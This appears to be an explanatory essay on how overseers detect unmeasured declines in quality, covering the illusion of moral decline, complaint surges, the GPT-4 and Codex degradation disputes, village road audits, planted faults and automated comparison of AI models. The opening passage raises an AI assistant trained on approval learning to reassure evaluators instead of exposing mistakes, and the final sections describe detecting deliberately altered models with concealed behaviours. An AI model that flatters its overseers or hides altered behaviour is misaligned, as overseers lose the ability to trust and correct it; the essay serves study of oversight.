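The experiments give some reason for caution about AI judges. Wu tested whether 15 language models would notice that someone had swapped their choices. The models nearly always noticed when they could see their earlier reasoning, apparently by matching the text, but missed more than half of the swaps when they couldn't. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely used mistakes that look right to test the AI assistants that help human evaluators. Shulman's reply depends on how well these assistants find such mistakes, because an assistant trained only on its users' approval could learn to reassure them instead.

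## Reports of decline that are mistaken

When nobody measures a quality, an overseer often first hears of its decline from people who say things have got worse. But people also say this when nothing has changed, and sometimes when things have improved.

### The belief that people used to be kinder

*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) compiles 177 survey questions about whether other people's morality had changed. Pollsters put these questions to about 221,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, a majority answered that morality had declined, and the share who said so did not change significantly over that period. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

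Participants also rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a seven-point scale. In one sample of 347 Americans, the average rating was 5.20 for the year the participant was born, 4.89 for the year they turned 20, and 4.28 for 2020. Older participants saw a larger total decline only because they were judging a longer period. They saw the same decline per year as younger participants.

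If everyday morality had been falling for decades, people's descriptions of the present should have become gloomier. Mastroianni and Gilbert checked this with 107 questions about the present, such as whether the respondent had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. Pollsters had asked each question at least twice, ten or more years apart, and about 4.5 million Americans had answered. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers.

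Someone who wants to know whether a service has declined can ask customers if it has got worse, which relies on their memory, or ask customers every year about their latest visit and compare the recorded answers.

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases together produce the illusion of moral decline. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, and the news reports plenty of it, so the present looks bad. They also forget bad events sooner than good ones, or stop feeling strongly about them, which makes the past look better. Suppose people hear of 60 bad acts and 40 good ones every year, and after 20 years remember 20 of the bad ones and 35 of the good ones from any given year. Good acts then seem to have fallen from 64% of the total to 40%, although conduct hasn't changed.

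If this is right, the illusion should weaken when people judge those they know personally, since they hear more good things about them, and when they judge times before their own birth, which they can't remember. Both predictions held. Participants thought that people in general had become less moral between 2005 and 2020, but that the people they knew had become more moral. They also saw no decline in the decades before they were born. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* (2024) repeated the test for earlier decades with 533 people and found the same pattern. Mastroianni and Gilbert caution that these results make their explanation plausible without proving it, since people may think well of their friends for many other reasons.

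This seems to contradict the research on shifting baselines, in which people forget how good things used to be. The results may differ because fishers remember their own catches, while Mastroianni and Gilbert's participants judged millions of strangers. The participants also did better on specific questions. For example, 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved. An overseer may therefore learn more by asking customers about particular experiences than by asking whether the service is getting worse.

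### Did morality really stay the same?

Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* argues that the surveys about the present can't support such a strong conclusion. Most of them cover roughly 2000 to 2015, a short period for detecting a slow decline. The only series that starts in the 1960s measures how many people would be afraid to walk alone at night near their home. The share was 34% then and is 37% now, although the violent crime rate is about two and a half times as high. One reason may be that many people moved to safer suburbs. Surveys about recent clinic visits can mislead in the same way if dissatisfied patients have stopped going.

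Another series shows that the share of Americans who trust other people fell from about 45% to 30% over roughly 50 years, yet Mastroianni and Gilbert's method classifies this as a negligible change. Their measure, the share of variation explained by the year, is easily misread. If trust fell steadily from 45% to 30%, the year would explain only

(0.15² / 12) / (0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.8%

of the variation in individual answers. The top of the fraction is the variance of the yearly averages, and the bottom is the variance of all the answers. Most of the variation is between people in the same year, so the figure is tiny even though a third of the trusting share has disappeared. By the same formula, a figure of 0.3% is compatible with a change of about nine percentage points. The measure ignores direction, so some of these changes may have been improvements.

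*Bad to worse?* (Just the Social Facts, 2026) also disputes that belief in decline has been constant. Its author had earlier concluded from survey data that Americans' views of moral conditions became more negative in the 1960s. If so, the belief responds at least partly to events.

Astral Codex Ten proposes that each generation judges the world by the standards it learned when young. Someone who learned in the 1940s that morality meant going to church and staying chaste until marriage has seen a real decline by that standard. Similarly, a customer who says a program has got worse may be right about the feature they miss, even if most users prefer the new version. To support its proposal, the blog notes that people rated the time 40 years before their birth slightly lower than the time 20 years before it. But Clearer Thinking found the two ratings equal for practical purposes, so this support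 is weak.

The evidence that morality stayed the same is therefore much less convincing than the evidence that people nearly always say it has declined. The second finding alone is a problem for an overseer, because if most people report a decline in every decade, the overseer learns very little from hearing it again in this one.

### Problems that seem as common as ever

People can also fail to notice an improvement because they change what they count as a problem. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked people to judge series of dots, faces and requests. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to see innocuous ones as unethical. This happened even when the researchers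 warned people about the effect and paid them to resist it.

Suppose an editor rejects the worst 10% of articles, and the articles then improve by one standard deviation. If quality follows a normal distribution, an editor who keeps the old standard will now reject only about 1%. If the editor raises the standard by half as much as the articles improved, the rejection rate will be about 4%. If the editor raises it by the full amount, the rate will still be 10%, and anyone who treats that rate as a measure of quality will conclude that the articles haven't improved.

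The editor may have good reason to raise the standard, since smaller errors deserve more attention once serious ones are rare. But the higher standard changes what counts as an error, so it is a mistake to compare this year's count directly with last year's.

These results look like the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for rare targets become more reluctant to report them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that which effect occurs depends on feedback. People tend to miss rare targets if they learn after each judgement whether they were right, and tend to widen the category if they don't. Customers rarely find out whether their complaints were justified, so they seem more likely to widen the category. If they do, complaints could continue at the old rate after a service has improved.

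### How much a surge in complaints reveals

Signal detection theory applies to complaints as well as to visual searches. Sensitivity is how well the number of complaints distinguishes weeks when quality dropped from ordinary weeks, and the criterion is how many complaints the overseer counts as a surge.

Suppose quality drops in 2% of weeks. Complaints surge in 80% of those weeks, but also in 10% of the others, perhaps because of a viral post or a holiday. In 1,000 weeks:

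- Quality drops in 20 weeks, and complaints surge in 16 of them.
- Quality doesn't drop in 980 weeks, and complaints surge in 98 of them.

Only 16 of the 114 surges, or 14%, reflect a real drop in quality, because ordinary weeks are so much more common than weeks with a drop. The overseer needs this figure when a surge occurs, but it is easy to confuse with the 80% chance of a surge when quality has dropped.

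The surge is still useful evidence because it raises the probability of a real drop from 2% to 14%, while a week without a surge lowers it to about 0.5%. Investigating every surge is worthwhile if catching a drop saves more than about seven times the cost of an investigation.

Raising the criterion makes each alarm more credible but misses more real drops. In this example, *d*′, the measure of sensitivity, is about 2.1. If it stays the same and complaints follow a normal distribution in both kinds of week, the overseer can choose among these results:

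| Ordinary weeks with a surge | Real drops with a surge | Surges that reflect a real drop |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 6% |
| 10% | 80% | 14% |
| 1% | 42% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 77% |

If a second sign of decline is as informative as the complaints and independent of them, it raises the chance of a real drop to 57%. Independence is hard to get, though, because many people may complain after reading the same post.

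Knowing what else happened that week also helps. If the company has just released an update, and one in five of its updates harms quality, there is a 67% chance that the same surge reflects a real drop.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the spring and summer of 2023, many GPT-4 users were convinced that it had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June versions of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. Each version was asked whether 500 numbers were prime, and was also tested on whether its answers to 50 easy programming problems ran unedited and passed the tests.

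| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers about primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Code that ran as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted that all 500 numbers used to test whether GPT-4 could identify primes were prime. A program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero, though neither can tell primes from other numbers.

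Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers, which are not prime. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", and they judged all four models equally bad. Even when a model listed the possible divisors, it usually didn't check them. In signal detection terms, GPT-4's criterion had changed, and a test with only primes can't show whether its sensitivity had changed too.

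The dispute continued in October 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published a revised version of their paper with composites in the test and reported that GPT-4's accuracy had still fallen, from 84% to 51%. The two sides may have used composites of different difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by looking only at the last digit. If the revised test included such easy numbers, the March version may have correctly identified many of them as composite. The June version had stopped writing out its reasoning and usually answered only yes or no, which could explain why it did no better than guessing. The original figures greatly exaggerated the change, but some of the decline may have been real.

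The programming result also depends on what people wanted from the model. The June version of GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the automatic checker from running it. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks and retested the code for the revised version of their paper, the June code did better than the March code. Someone who copied the code by hand would probably not have noticed a decline, but a company whose software ran the model's output directly would have found that most of it no longer worked. Narayanan and Kapoor make the similar, more general point that a model may keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a familiar prompt, and that knowing the ability is still there doesn't help a user whose method has stopped working.

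None of this shows what users had noticed before the paper appeared. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were seeing more of GPT-4's flaws now that the novelty had worn off. He also complained that OpenAI changed its models without saying what it had changed, which made the question hard to settle. Regular records would help, because a researcher with only two versions to compare can't tell a lasting decline from ordinary ups and downs. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that collected ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily.

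### Complaints about Codex

In the autumn of 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had got worse. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, people described hangs, a possible outage and poor work on small tasks, so one surge of complaints could be about several different problems.

OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes the investigation that followed. The team had seen no decline in its own experience or in its main product figures, but it assigned some of its best engineers to the question full-time for a week. Employees switched to the same setup as customers, and a new feedback tool let engineers trace a bad conversation to the machine that produced it.

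The team found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline. It did find several smaller problems:

- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it.
- When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary. Accuracy fell with each summary in a session, and a growing share of sessions used them.
- A bug sometimes made Codex switch languages in the middle of a sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
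- Codex sometimes retried a slow task with ever longer time limits. Users said it had become slower, although OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved overall.

People were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, and simpler setups did better in OpenAI's tests. Some users may have got worse results because they had changed how they used Codex. The claim that Codex as a whole was steadily getting worse looks mistaken, but many of the people who made it had probably run into a real problem.

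The investigation also missed a fault introduced in a version of Codex released on 1 October, a month before OpenAI published its findings. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, traces the fault to a security precaution that deleted settings telling other programs where to find shared software libraries. Without those settings, some scientific and graphics-processor programs switched to much slower methods without showing an error. In one test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it the next day, 100 days after the release.

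This account comes from the person who found the fault, but OpenAI acknowledged when describing the fix that deleting the settings could cause significant performance issues. The fault can't explain the complaints from September, and it slowed only some users' programs without making the model less capable. But for those users, "Codex feels slow" was an accurate report. So an overseer who investigates a complaint and finds nothing can't be certain that it was a false alarm.

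### Whether web search has got worse

Many people say that search engines have declined. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of product reviews on the web contained affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader buys something, but most of the search results did. Pages that relied more on such links also tended to have simpler text. The study concludes that all three search engines have serious trouble with pages designed to rank highly.

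The study is good evidence that search for product reviews works badly, but people complain that search used to work better. The study began after those complaints had started, so it has no baseline from the period people remember, and it lasted only a year, which is too short to test for a decline over a decade. It also covers only searches for product reviews, where sites have an unusually strong financial motive to rank at the top.

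Even a complete archive of old results would leave some doubt about why search results got worse. If the web has filled up with poor reviews, a search engine may return worse pages despite having become better at choosing among them. Users would be right to report a decline, even though an engineer who compared the old and new ranking methods on the same pages would find that the new one was better.

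### What false alarms cost

Acting on a false alarm can waste money and undo useful changes. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite a 2015 survey in which 76% of Americans said that addressing the country's moral breakdown should be a high priority for the government. If the breakdown is imaginary, money spent on it would do more good elsewhere. But an investigation can be useful even when the complaint that prompted it is wrong, as OpenAI's list of repairs to Codex shows.

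Dismissing complaints has its own risks. Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish reports of real faults in Claude from normal variation in feedback. A company that dismisses complaints can lose its customers' trust even if the complaints are mistaken. When OpenAI denied in 2023 that it had made GPT-4 worse, many users who had complained saw the denial as gaslighting, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

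False alarms also make it tempting to ignore the next warning. In the example with 1,000 weeks, there are about six surges in complaints a year. An overseer who investigates all of them has a 47% chance of finding no real drop behind the first five, which occur over about ten months. The overseer might well conclude that complaints are noise and stop investigating. They would then miss a real drop signaled by a surge about once every 14 months. An overseer who knows that only one surge in seven reflects a real drop would expect such a run of false alarms and keep investigating.

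## Inspections, complaints and fixed references

People often can't settle whether something has got worse because nobody kept an earlier sample. If samples survive, people can compare old with new directly instead of relying on memory. Nobody has to predict which quality will decline.

### Comparing old and new blind

People have long complained that standards have fallen in A-level mathematics, an exam that many school leavers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take before university. An examiner who has heard these complaints may be more generous to a script that looks old. Jones, Wheadon and colleagues, in *Fifty years of A-level mathematics*, therefore removed the clues to a script's age:

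1. They took 66 scripts from the exam regulator's archive. The scripts dated from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012 and had grades of A, B or E (the lowest pass).
2. They typeset every question afresh, and a researcher copied out all the answers by hand.
3. They showed pairs of answers to 20 doctoral students of mathematics, who decided each time which of the two candidates was the better mathematician.
4. From 5,000 such decisions, a statistical model estimated a quality score for each answer. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the model's probability that a judge prefers the first is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

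In a survey afterwards, none of the judges suggested that the study was about standards over time.

Candidates with a B in 1996 or 2012 seemed about as good as candidates with an E in the 1960s. Jones and his colleagues found no evidence of a further decline after 1996. Scripts from 2012 scored 0.29 higher on average, which means a judge would prefer a typical 2012 answer to a 1996 one about 57% of the time. But this comparison used only 12 scripts from each year, and the 95% confidence interval for that percentage runs from about 37% to 75%, so a moderate decline is still possible.

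Candidates in the 1960s might have looked better only because their questions were easier to answer in full. If so, a perfect answer to a 1960s question should look less impressive than a perfect answer to a modern one. The researchers wrote perfect answers to both sets of questions, and the judges still tended to prefer the answers to the 1960s questions.

The judges didn't need a list of skills to look for, which helps a lot when nobody knows what has declined. Jones and colleagues describe an earlier study in which examiners marked 1963 scripts by 1973 criteria, and so ignored achievements that no longer fitted the syllabus. Asking judges an open question avoids this problem, but they still apply the values of their own time, and mathematicians in 1964 might have admired different answers.

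The archive also had no scripts from the 1970s or 1980s, so the study can't show when in those 28 years standards fell. Keeping and comparing scripts is expensive. QCA, then England's exam regulator, had up to 100 specialists review about 2,000 scripts a year, in a programme that has since ended. In *Comparing examination standards without graded candidate scripts*, Jones, Foster and Hunter (2022) tried to compare standards without using candidates' answers, but they still had to typeset the exam papers in a consistent format.

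### Measuring old samples in new ways

Researchers can also use stored samples to answer questions that nobody had asked when the samples were stored. Rothamsted, an English research station, has grown wheat on the same field since 1843 and kept samples of grain and soil. *Evidence of decreasing mineral density in wheat grain* (2008) reports that the grain's zinc, iron, copper and magnesium content was stable until the mid-1960s and then fell significantly. The fall coincided with the introduction of short, high-yielding varieties.

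This closely resembles the decline of an unmeasured quality under optimization, with yield as the headline metric. The decline began about 40 years before this measurement, although earlier studies of food tables had suggested a fall. Without the old grain, it would have been much harder to date. Comparisons with the old soil showed that mineral concentrations at Rothamsted had stayed the same or risen, which counts against the claim that intensive farming had used up the soil's minerals.

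*Assessing the evolution of wheat grain traits during the last 166 years* (2020) added specimens from plant collections around the world and found that protein had also fallen while carbohydrate had risen. The cause of the decline is less certain. The review *Effects of Agricultural Intensification on Mediterranean Diets* describes the Rothamsted results as circumstantial evidence that the short varieties take up or distribute minerals differently.

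Grain and exam scripts keep for decades, and a software company can save an old version that still runs. A nurse's manner can be preserved only by recording it, which intrudes on patients. Detecting a small decline also takes many comparisons. If judges prefer the old sample 60% of the time, about 190 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If they prefer it 55% of the time, it takes about 780.

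### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

An overseer without old samples can still inspect some current cases thoroughly. If those cases are chosen at random, nobody can prepare only the ones that will be inspected. Expecting an inspection can also change how people behave, as Olken found in a randomized experiment (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007).

In 2003, each of 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical project cost about $8,900, and officials could steal by reporting more material or labour than they had paid for. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, 283 randomly selected villages learned that auditors would definitely check theirs.

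Olken measured theft by sending his own engineers to the finished roads. They dug ten holes at random points in each road to measure the materials, and he combined their results with local prices and wages to estimate what the road had cost. The team also built four short test roads to find out how much material goes missing without theft. Villagers heard nothing about this survey until the engineers arrived.

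In Olken's study, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing in villages with the usual small chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages certain to be audited. The size of the effect is uncertain, since one analysis reduces it to 4.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When Olken included related work such as culverts and retaining walls, the effect was about nine points in every analysis.

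The threat of an audit seems to have caused most of the reduction in missing spending. Villages already audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first audit. An audit cost about $335 and reduced missing spending by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit for much less money, but he did not test this.

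The auditors had a checklist and found something wrong in 90% of villages, mostly procedural problems such as badly kept ledgers and missing receipts. They did not look at who got the jobs. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road in audited villages, where the average for all households was 30%. Olken thinks favouring relatives may have partly replaced theft, though he says the evidence isn't definitive. An inspection that always examines the same things can push misconduct towards what it leaves out.

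An inspector who doesn't follow a checklist could find such problems, if the sample includes them. If a fault affects a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random inspections include at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An overseer needs 59 inspections for a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty case if the fault affects 5% of cases, and 299 if it affects 1%. The inspector must also recognize the fault. An inspector may miss a slight decline that affects every case if they have come to see it as normal. Giving the inspector old samples to compare with the new ones would help.

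### Villagers as inspectors

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. Officials had to explain their spending at village meetings, which few ordinary people attended because Javanese villagers consider it rude to come without an invitation. In some villages, Olken's team sent 300 or 500 invitations per meeting. In others, it sent the invitations with an anonymous comment form about the project, and someone read out a summary of the comments at the meeting.

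Invitations alone raised attendance by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which could be chance. The invitations did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 points. Workers had a personal reason to make sure they were paid, while better materials would benefit the whole village and were nobody's particular responsibility.

People also can't complain about a loss they don't notice. Villagers' beliefs about corruption were essentially unrelated to how much material was missing, even though nearly all the missing money came from exaggerated quantities.

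The comment forms reduced missing spending by about five to nine points when schoolchildren took them home, but had no measurable effect when neighbourhood heads handed them out. The villages where the heads distributed the forms had more missing money but more favourable comments, probably because the heads gave the forms to people who supported the project. An overseer should therefore be suspicious of feedback that the people under scrutiny have collected.

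The effect of community monitoring may depend on what other checks are in place. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data and found that the invitations and forms had a large effect in villages where an audit was not guaranteed and no effect where it was. Perhaps villagers see less reason to check the accounts themselves when professional auditors are coming.

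### Patients' comments and hospital inspections

In England the Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals, but it can't inspect them all every year. After the scandal at Mid Staffordshire, it chose which to inspect partly by using a tool that combined about 150 routine indicators. *Wisdom of patients* (Griffiths and Leaver, 2017) cites earlier research in which the tool's predictions were wrong more often than right.

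They used patients' comments instead, collecting reviews from Facebook and two feedback websites and using software to pick out 20,914 relevant messages from 1.3 million on Twitter. Each comment had a rating from one to five stars, given by the patient or estimated by the software. They compared each hospital's average rating over the 90 days before an inspection with the inspectors' verdict. The table shows what would have happened if the CQC had been able to inspect only the 80 hospitals with the lowest averages.

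| Hospitals | Inadequate | Requires improvement | Good | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with the lowest averages | 14 | 56 | 10 | 0 |
| Other 182 | 16 | 103 | 57 | 6 |

Of the 80 hospitals, 70 (87.5%) were in the two worst categories, compared with the 72% expected from a random choice. But more than half of the 30 hospitals in the worst category would not have been inspected. A random choice of 80 would have included about nine of those 30, about five fewer than the choice based on comments.

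Griffiths and Leaver did not test both methods on the same inspections, which weakens the evidence against the routine indicators. They recommend using comments together with figures such as death rates and staffing. Patients were better at identifying excellent hospitals than bad ones. Griffiths and Leaver suggest that patients may not have seen some of the problems inspectors found, though the inspectors' ratings could also be unreliable.

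### Who complains

The number of complaints depends on more than the amount of harm:

complaints = people harmed × share of them who complain.

Suppose 200 people a month get poor care and 10% of them complain. A year later, 400 people a month get poor care, but only 5% complain because people have learned that complaining achieves nothing. The overseer receives 20 complaints in both months. People who are very ill or confused, have no internet access, or fear reprisals may hardly appear in the figures. Griffiths and Leaver combined several websites partly because each attracts different people, but they acknowledge that some groups remain underrepresented.

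Open comments can describe problems that no form lists. *From 'Little Things' to 'Seagulls'*, a hospital study by Cox, Hewitt and colleagues, found consistently high scores for compassionate care across wards and types of patient, while patients' comments showed ways to improve. An overseer who looked only at the scores would have learned very little about what to change.

Someone has to read the complaints, and sorting them can lose evidence. According to the review *Involving Service Users in Care Regulation*, the Dutch health inspectorate handles complaints about severe or structural problems. A slow decline may produce hundreds of minor complaints and no severe one, so such a filter can miss it unless someone counts the minor complaints and notices the pattern.

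### Planting known faults

Old samples, inspections and complaints all depend on people recognizing a problem. An overseer can test how well people do this by planting faults in known places. Many airports do this with *threat image projection*. While a security officer examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, a computer sometimes adds a stored image of a prohibited item. It records whether the officer reports the item, then reveals that the image was a test.

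CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, mentions a study in which security officers' detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes under a high workload, then declined faster as the shift continued. The European Union limits each X-ray screening period to 20 minutes, although little is known about how performance changes over time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

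Planted faults also allow an overseer to estimate how many real ones got through:

real faults present ≈ real faults found × planted faults / planted faults found.

If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted faults and find 21 real ones, there were probably about 30 real faults, of which they missed nine. With only 50 planted faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%, which would mean between 26 and 37 real faults. Estimates for individual reviewers are even less certain. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends pooling results until the sample is large enough, and using a large library of images representative of the items screeners need to find.

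The calculation works only if real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, planned an experiment for the US aviation regulator to check whether artificial images looked as realistic as those of real threats. If an artificial knife has an unnaturally sharp outline, officers may learn to spot the outline, and their scores will exaggerate how many real knives they find.

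A high score also doesn't cover kinds of fault that the library doesn't contain. An overseer can plant a rude letter or a wrong diagnosis in a pile of records, but only after thinking of that kind of fault. Planting faults is more useful for testing the overseer's other methods. For example, a company could secretly give its reviewers some output from a deliberately weakened version of its product and see whether they report anything unusual. If they don't, their usual silence is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

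The main drawbacks of planting faults are the time it takes reviewers and the risk of losing track of a fault. An image of a bomb on a screen is harmless, but a planted error in a patient's record could injure someone if nobody removes it.

### Pairing a target with a figure it might harm

Managers can also use *paired metrics*, tracking each target alongside a measure that might worsen as people pursue it. A clinic that wants shorter waits could count how many patients return within a week with the same problem. If waits fall but more patients return, doctors may be rushing.

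Pairing a target with a second measure is inexpensive and often sensible, but it can reveal only harm that someone foresaw. At the Bristol Eye Hospital, a count of delayed follow-up appointments would have shown how managers were meeting their target for new patients. That pairing looks obvious now because we know what went wrong. In Indonesia, the auditors checked both the accounts and the roads, but not whether jobs went to relatives.

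A broad second figure covers more unforeseen harms than a narrow one. Many kinds of bad experience make customers less likely to return, so a firm that tracks return visits doesn't have to list them all. But a harm that affects few customers will barely change such a figure, which also depends on many other things.

Adding more pairs brings more false alarms. If a hospital watches 20 such figures, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is 64%. If managers' pay starts to depend on the second figure as well, that figure becomes another target, and qualities that neither figure covers can still decline.

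### Secret and changing assessments

People can't easily game an assessment if they don't know what it will reward. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) model this in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. A worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the worker knows the rules, they concentrate on the easier task. The employer can instead keep the worker uncertain about which task will earn more.

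In a simplified example, a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks, and she would give up as much as $2 an hour to do the easier one instead of the harder one. If every hour earns $5, she spends all ten on the easier task and earns $50. Suppose instead that the employer tosses a coin after she has finished to decide which task pays $10 an hour and which pays nothing. Ten hours on the easier task would then earn her either $100 or nothing. If she values an uncertain payment at its average minus 0.005 times its variance, her best choice is seven hours on the easier task and three on the harder one, which earns her either $70 or $30.

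The uncertainty makes her work more balanced, but by this rule the remaining risk is as bad for her as losing $2, and the employer may have to compensate her for it. Ederer and colleagues show that uncertain schemes are still sometimes better than transparent ones. Their argument depends on the worker disliking risk. A worker who cares only about average pay would treat the coin toss as $5 an hour for either task and spend all ten hours on the easier one. Ordinary reinforcement learning also maximizes average reward, so randomly changing the weights on two rewards would not by itself make an AI model balance them.

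Random choice has another advantage that doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Suppose an inspector can check only five of 50 qualities each year. If staff know which five, they gain nothing by looking after the other 45. If the inspector draws a new five at random each year, every quality has a 10% chance of being checked. The penalty for neglect must be large enough to matter at those odds, and year-to-year comparisons become harder because the inspector rarely checks the same quality twice in a row. Someone also has to list the 50 qualities, and any quality left off the list will never be checked.

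## Automated search for changes that nobody listed

A computer can compare thousands of outputs from an old and a new system and describe how they differ, so nobody has to name a quality before checking it. Designers could also make the system avoid changing whatever its objective leaves out, which would prevent some losses without anyone having to find them.

### Proposing differences and testing them

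Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, used one language model to guess how two sets of texts differ and another to check the guesses:

1. A classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, which helps to select texts that show the difference clearly.
2. GPT-3 reads five texts from each set and completes a sentence about how the second set differs. Repeating this with other texts produces 60 guesses, such as "is more positive".
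3. A second model takes 400 random pairs, each with one text from either set, and judges which text fits the guess better. A guess unrelated to the real difference scores about 50%.
4. The method keeps the five guesses with the highest scores.

They tried this on 54 pairs of text sets that people had already described. Without checking, a smaller GPT-3 model's guesses came close to the human description in only 4 cases. Checking the guesses raised this to 17, training the smaller model for the task raised it to 33, and using a larger model raised it to 41, or 76%. Checking helps because the model making the guesses sees only ten texts at a time and may describe a pattern that appears in those ten by chance.

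Many researchers had been using one collection to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The method also showed that this collection contrasts film reviews with plot summaries, which they had overlooked.

An overseer could compare a set of last year's outputs with a set of this year's, but testing many guesses about how they differ multiplies false alarms, as watching many figures does. With 60 independent guesses and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. Cutting the risk allowed for each guess to one-sixtieth of 5% brings the overall chance back to about 5%. Detecting a difference that appears in 60% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, then takes about 430 comparisons instead of 190. Even 1,000 guesses require only about 600 comparisons, so a wide search is practical if the overseer corrects for the number of guesses.

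A guess should also be checked against new texts, because it will naturally fit the texts that inspired it. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) therefore splits both collections in each pair, using one half of each for exploration and the other for validation.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares two AI models' answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o reads 20 pairs of answers and proposes scales on which they differ, such as formal to friendly. Two other models then judge new pairs on each scale, seeing every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The method drops a scale if the judges barely agree or if neither of the compared models consistently scores higher. It then looks for new scales in the pairs whose answers the existing scales can't tell apart. After three to five rounds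 it finds little more.

On real conversations, these scales identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time but predicted which answer people preferred only 61% of the time. Many of the differences may matter little to users, although preferences are hard to predict because people disagree.

In an earlier study, 200 people compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, which led to a list of ten observations. VibeCheck found most of them, but it missed that ChatGPT takes questions too literally and, more importantly, that it may invent facts. Dunlap and colleagues attribute both omissions to the GPT model that proposes the scales, since these are weaknesses of GPT models. A model that can't identify an invented fact as false won't report it as a difference. Using another company's model might help, but different models can miss the same things.

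### Tests on deliberately altered models

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tried two search methods on models with known alterations. In the first, a language model describes how two models' answers to each of 1,000 everyday prompts differ, and software groups similar descriptions. The second has a separate model read the answers, and looks for patterns in that model's internal activity that one set of answers triggers more often than the other. The researchers checked the results on 500 new prompts.

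The first altered model had learned to give risky financial advice, and both methods found that it encouraged harmful actions. One description of this harm applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but each time it matched the altered model's answer. At that rate, a sample of 20 pairs of answers would have about an even chance of including at least one example, while a sample of 1,000 would include about 34.

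A ranking can also obscure rare differences. If the overseer ranks differences by how much more often they appear in the new model, this one scores 3.4 points, the same as a difference that appears in every pair but identifies the right model only 51.7% of the time. Kempf and colleagues therefore report separately how often a difference appears and how reliably it identifies the model.

The second altered model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this and reported only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The model's answers to these prompts never stated the assumption, so comparing them could not have revealed it.

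Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. They confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Outsiders can therefore find unannounced changes in a commercial model by reading its answers. But nobody knows how many other differences there were, so this comparison can't show how many the search missed. Two altered models are also too few to estimate a success rate.

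### Comparing the inside of two models

A change may leave traces in a model's internal calculations even when it doesn't show in the model's responses to ordinary prompts. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Some patterns in these numbers, called *features*, correspond to recognizable ideas, such as copyright.

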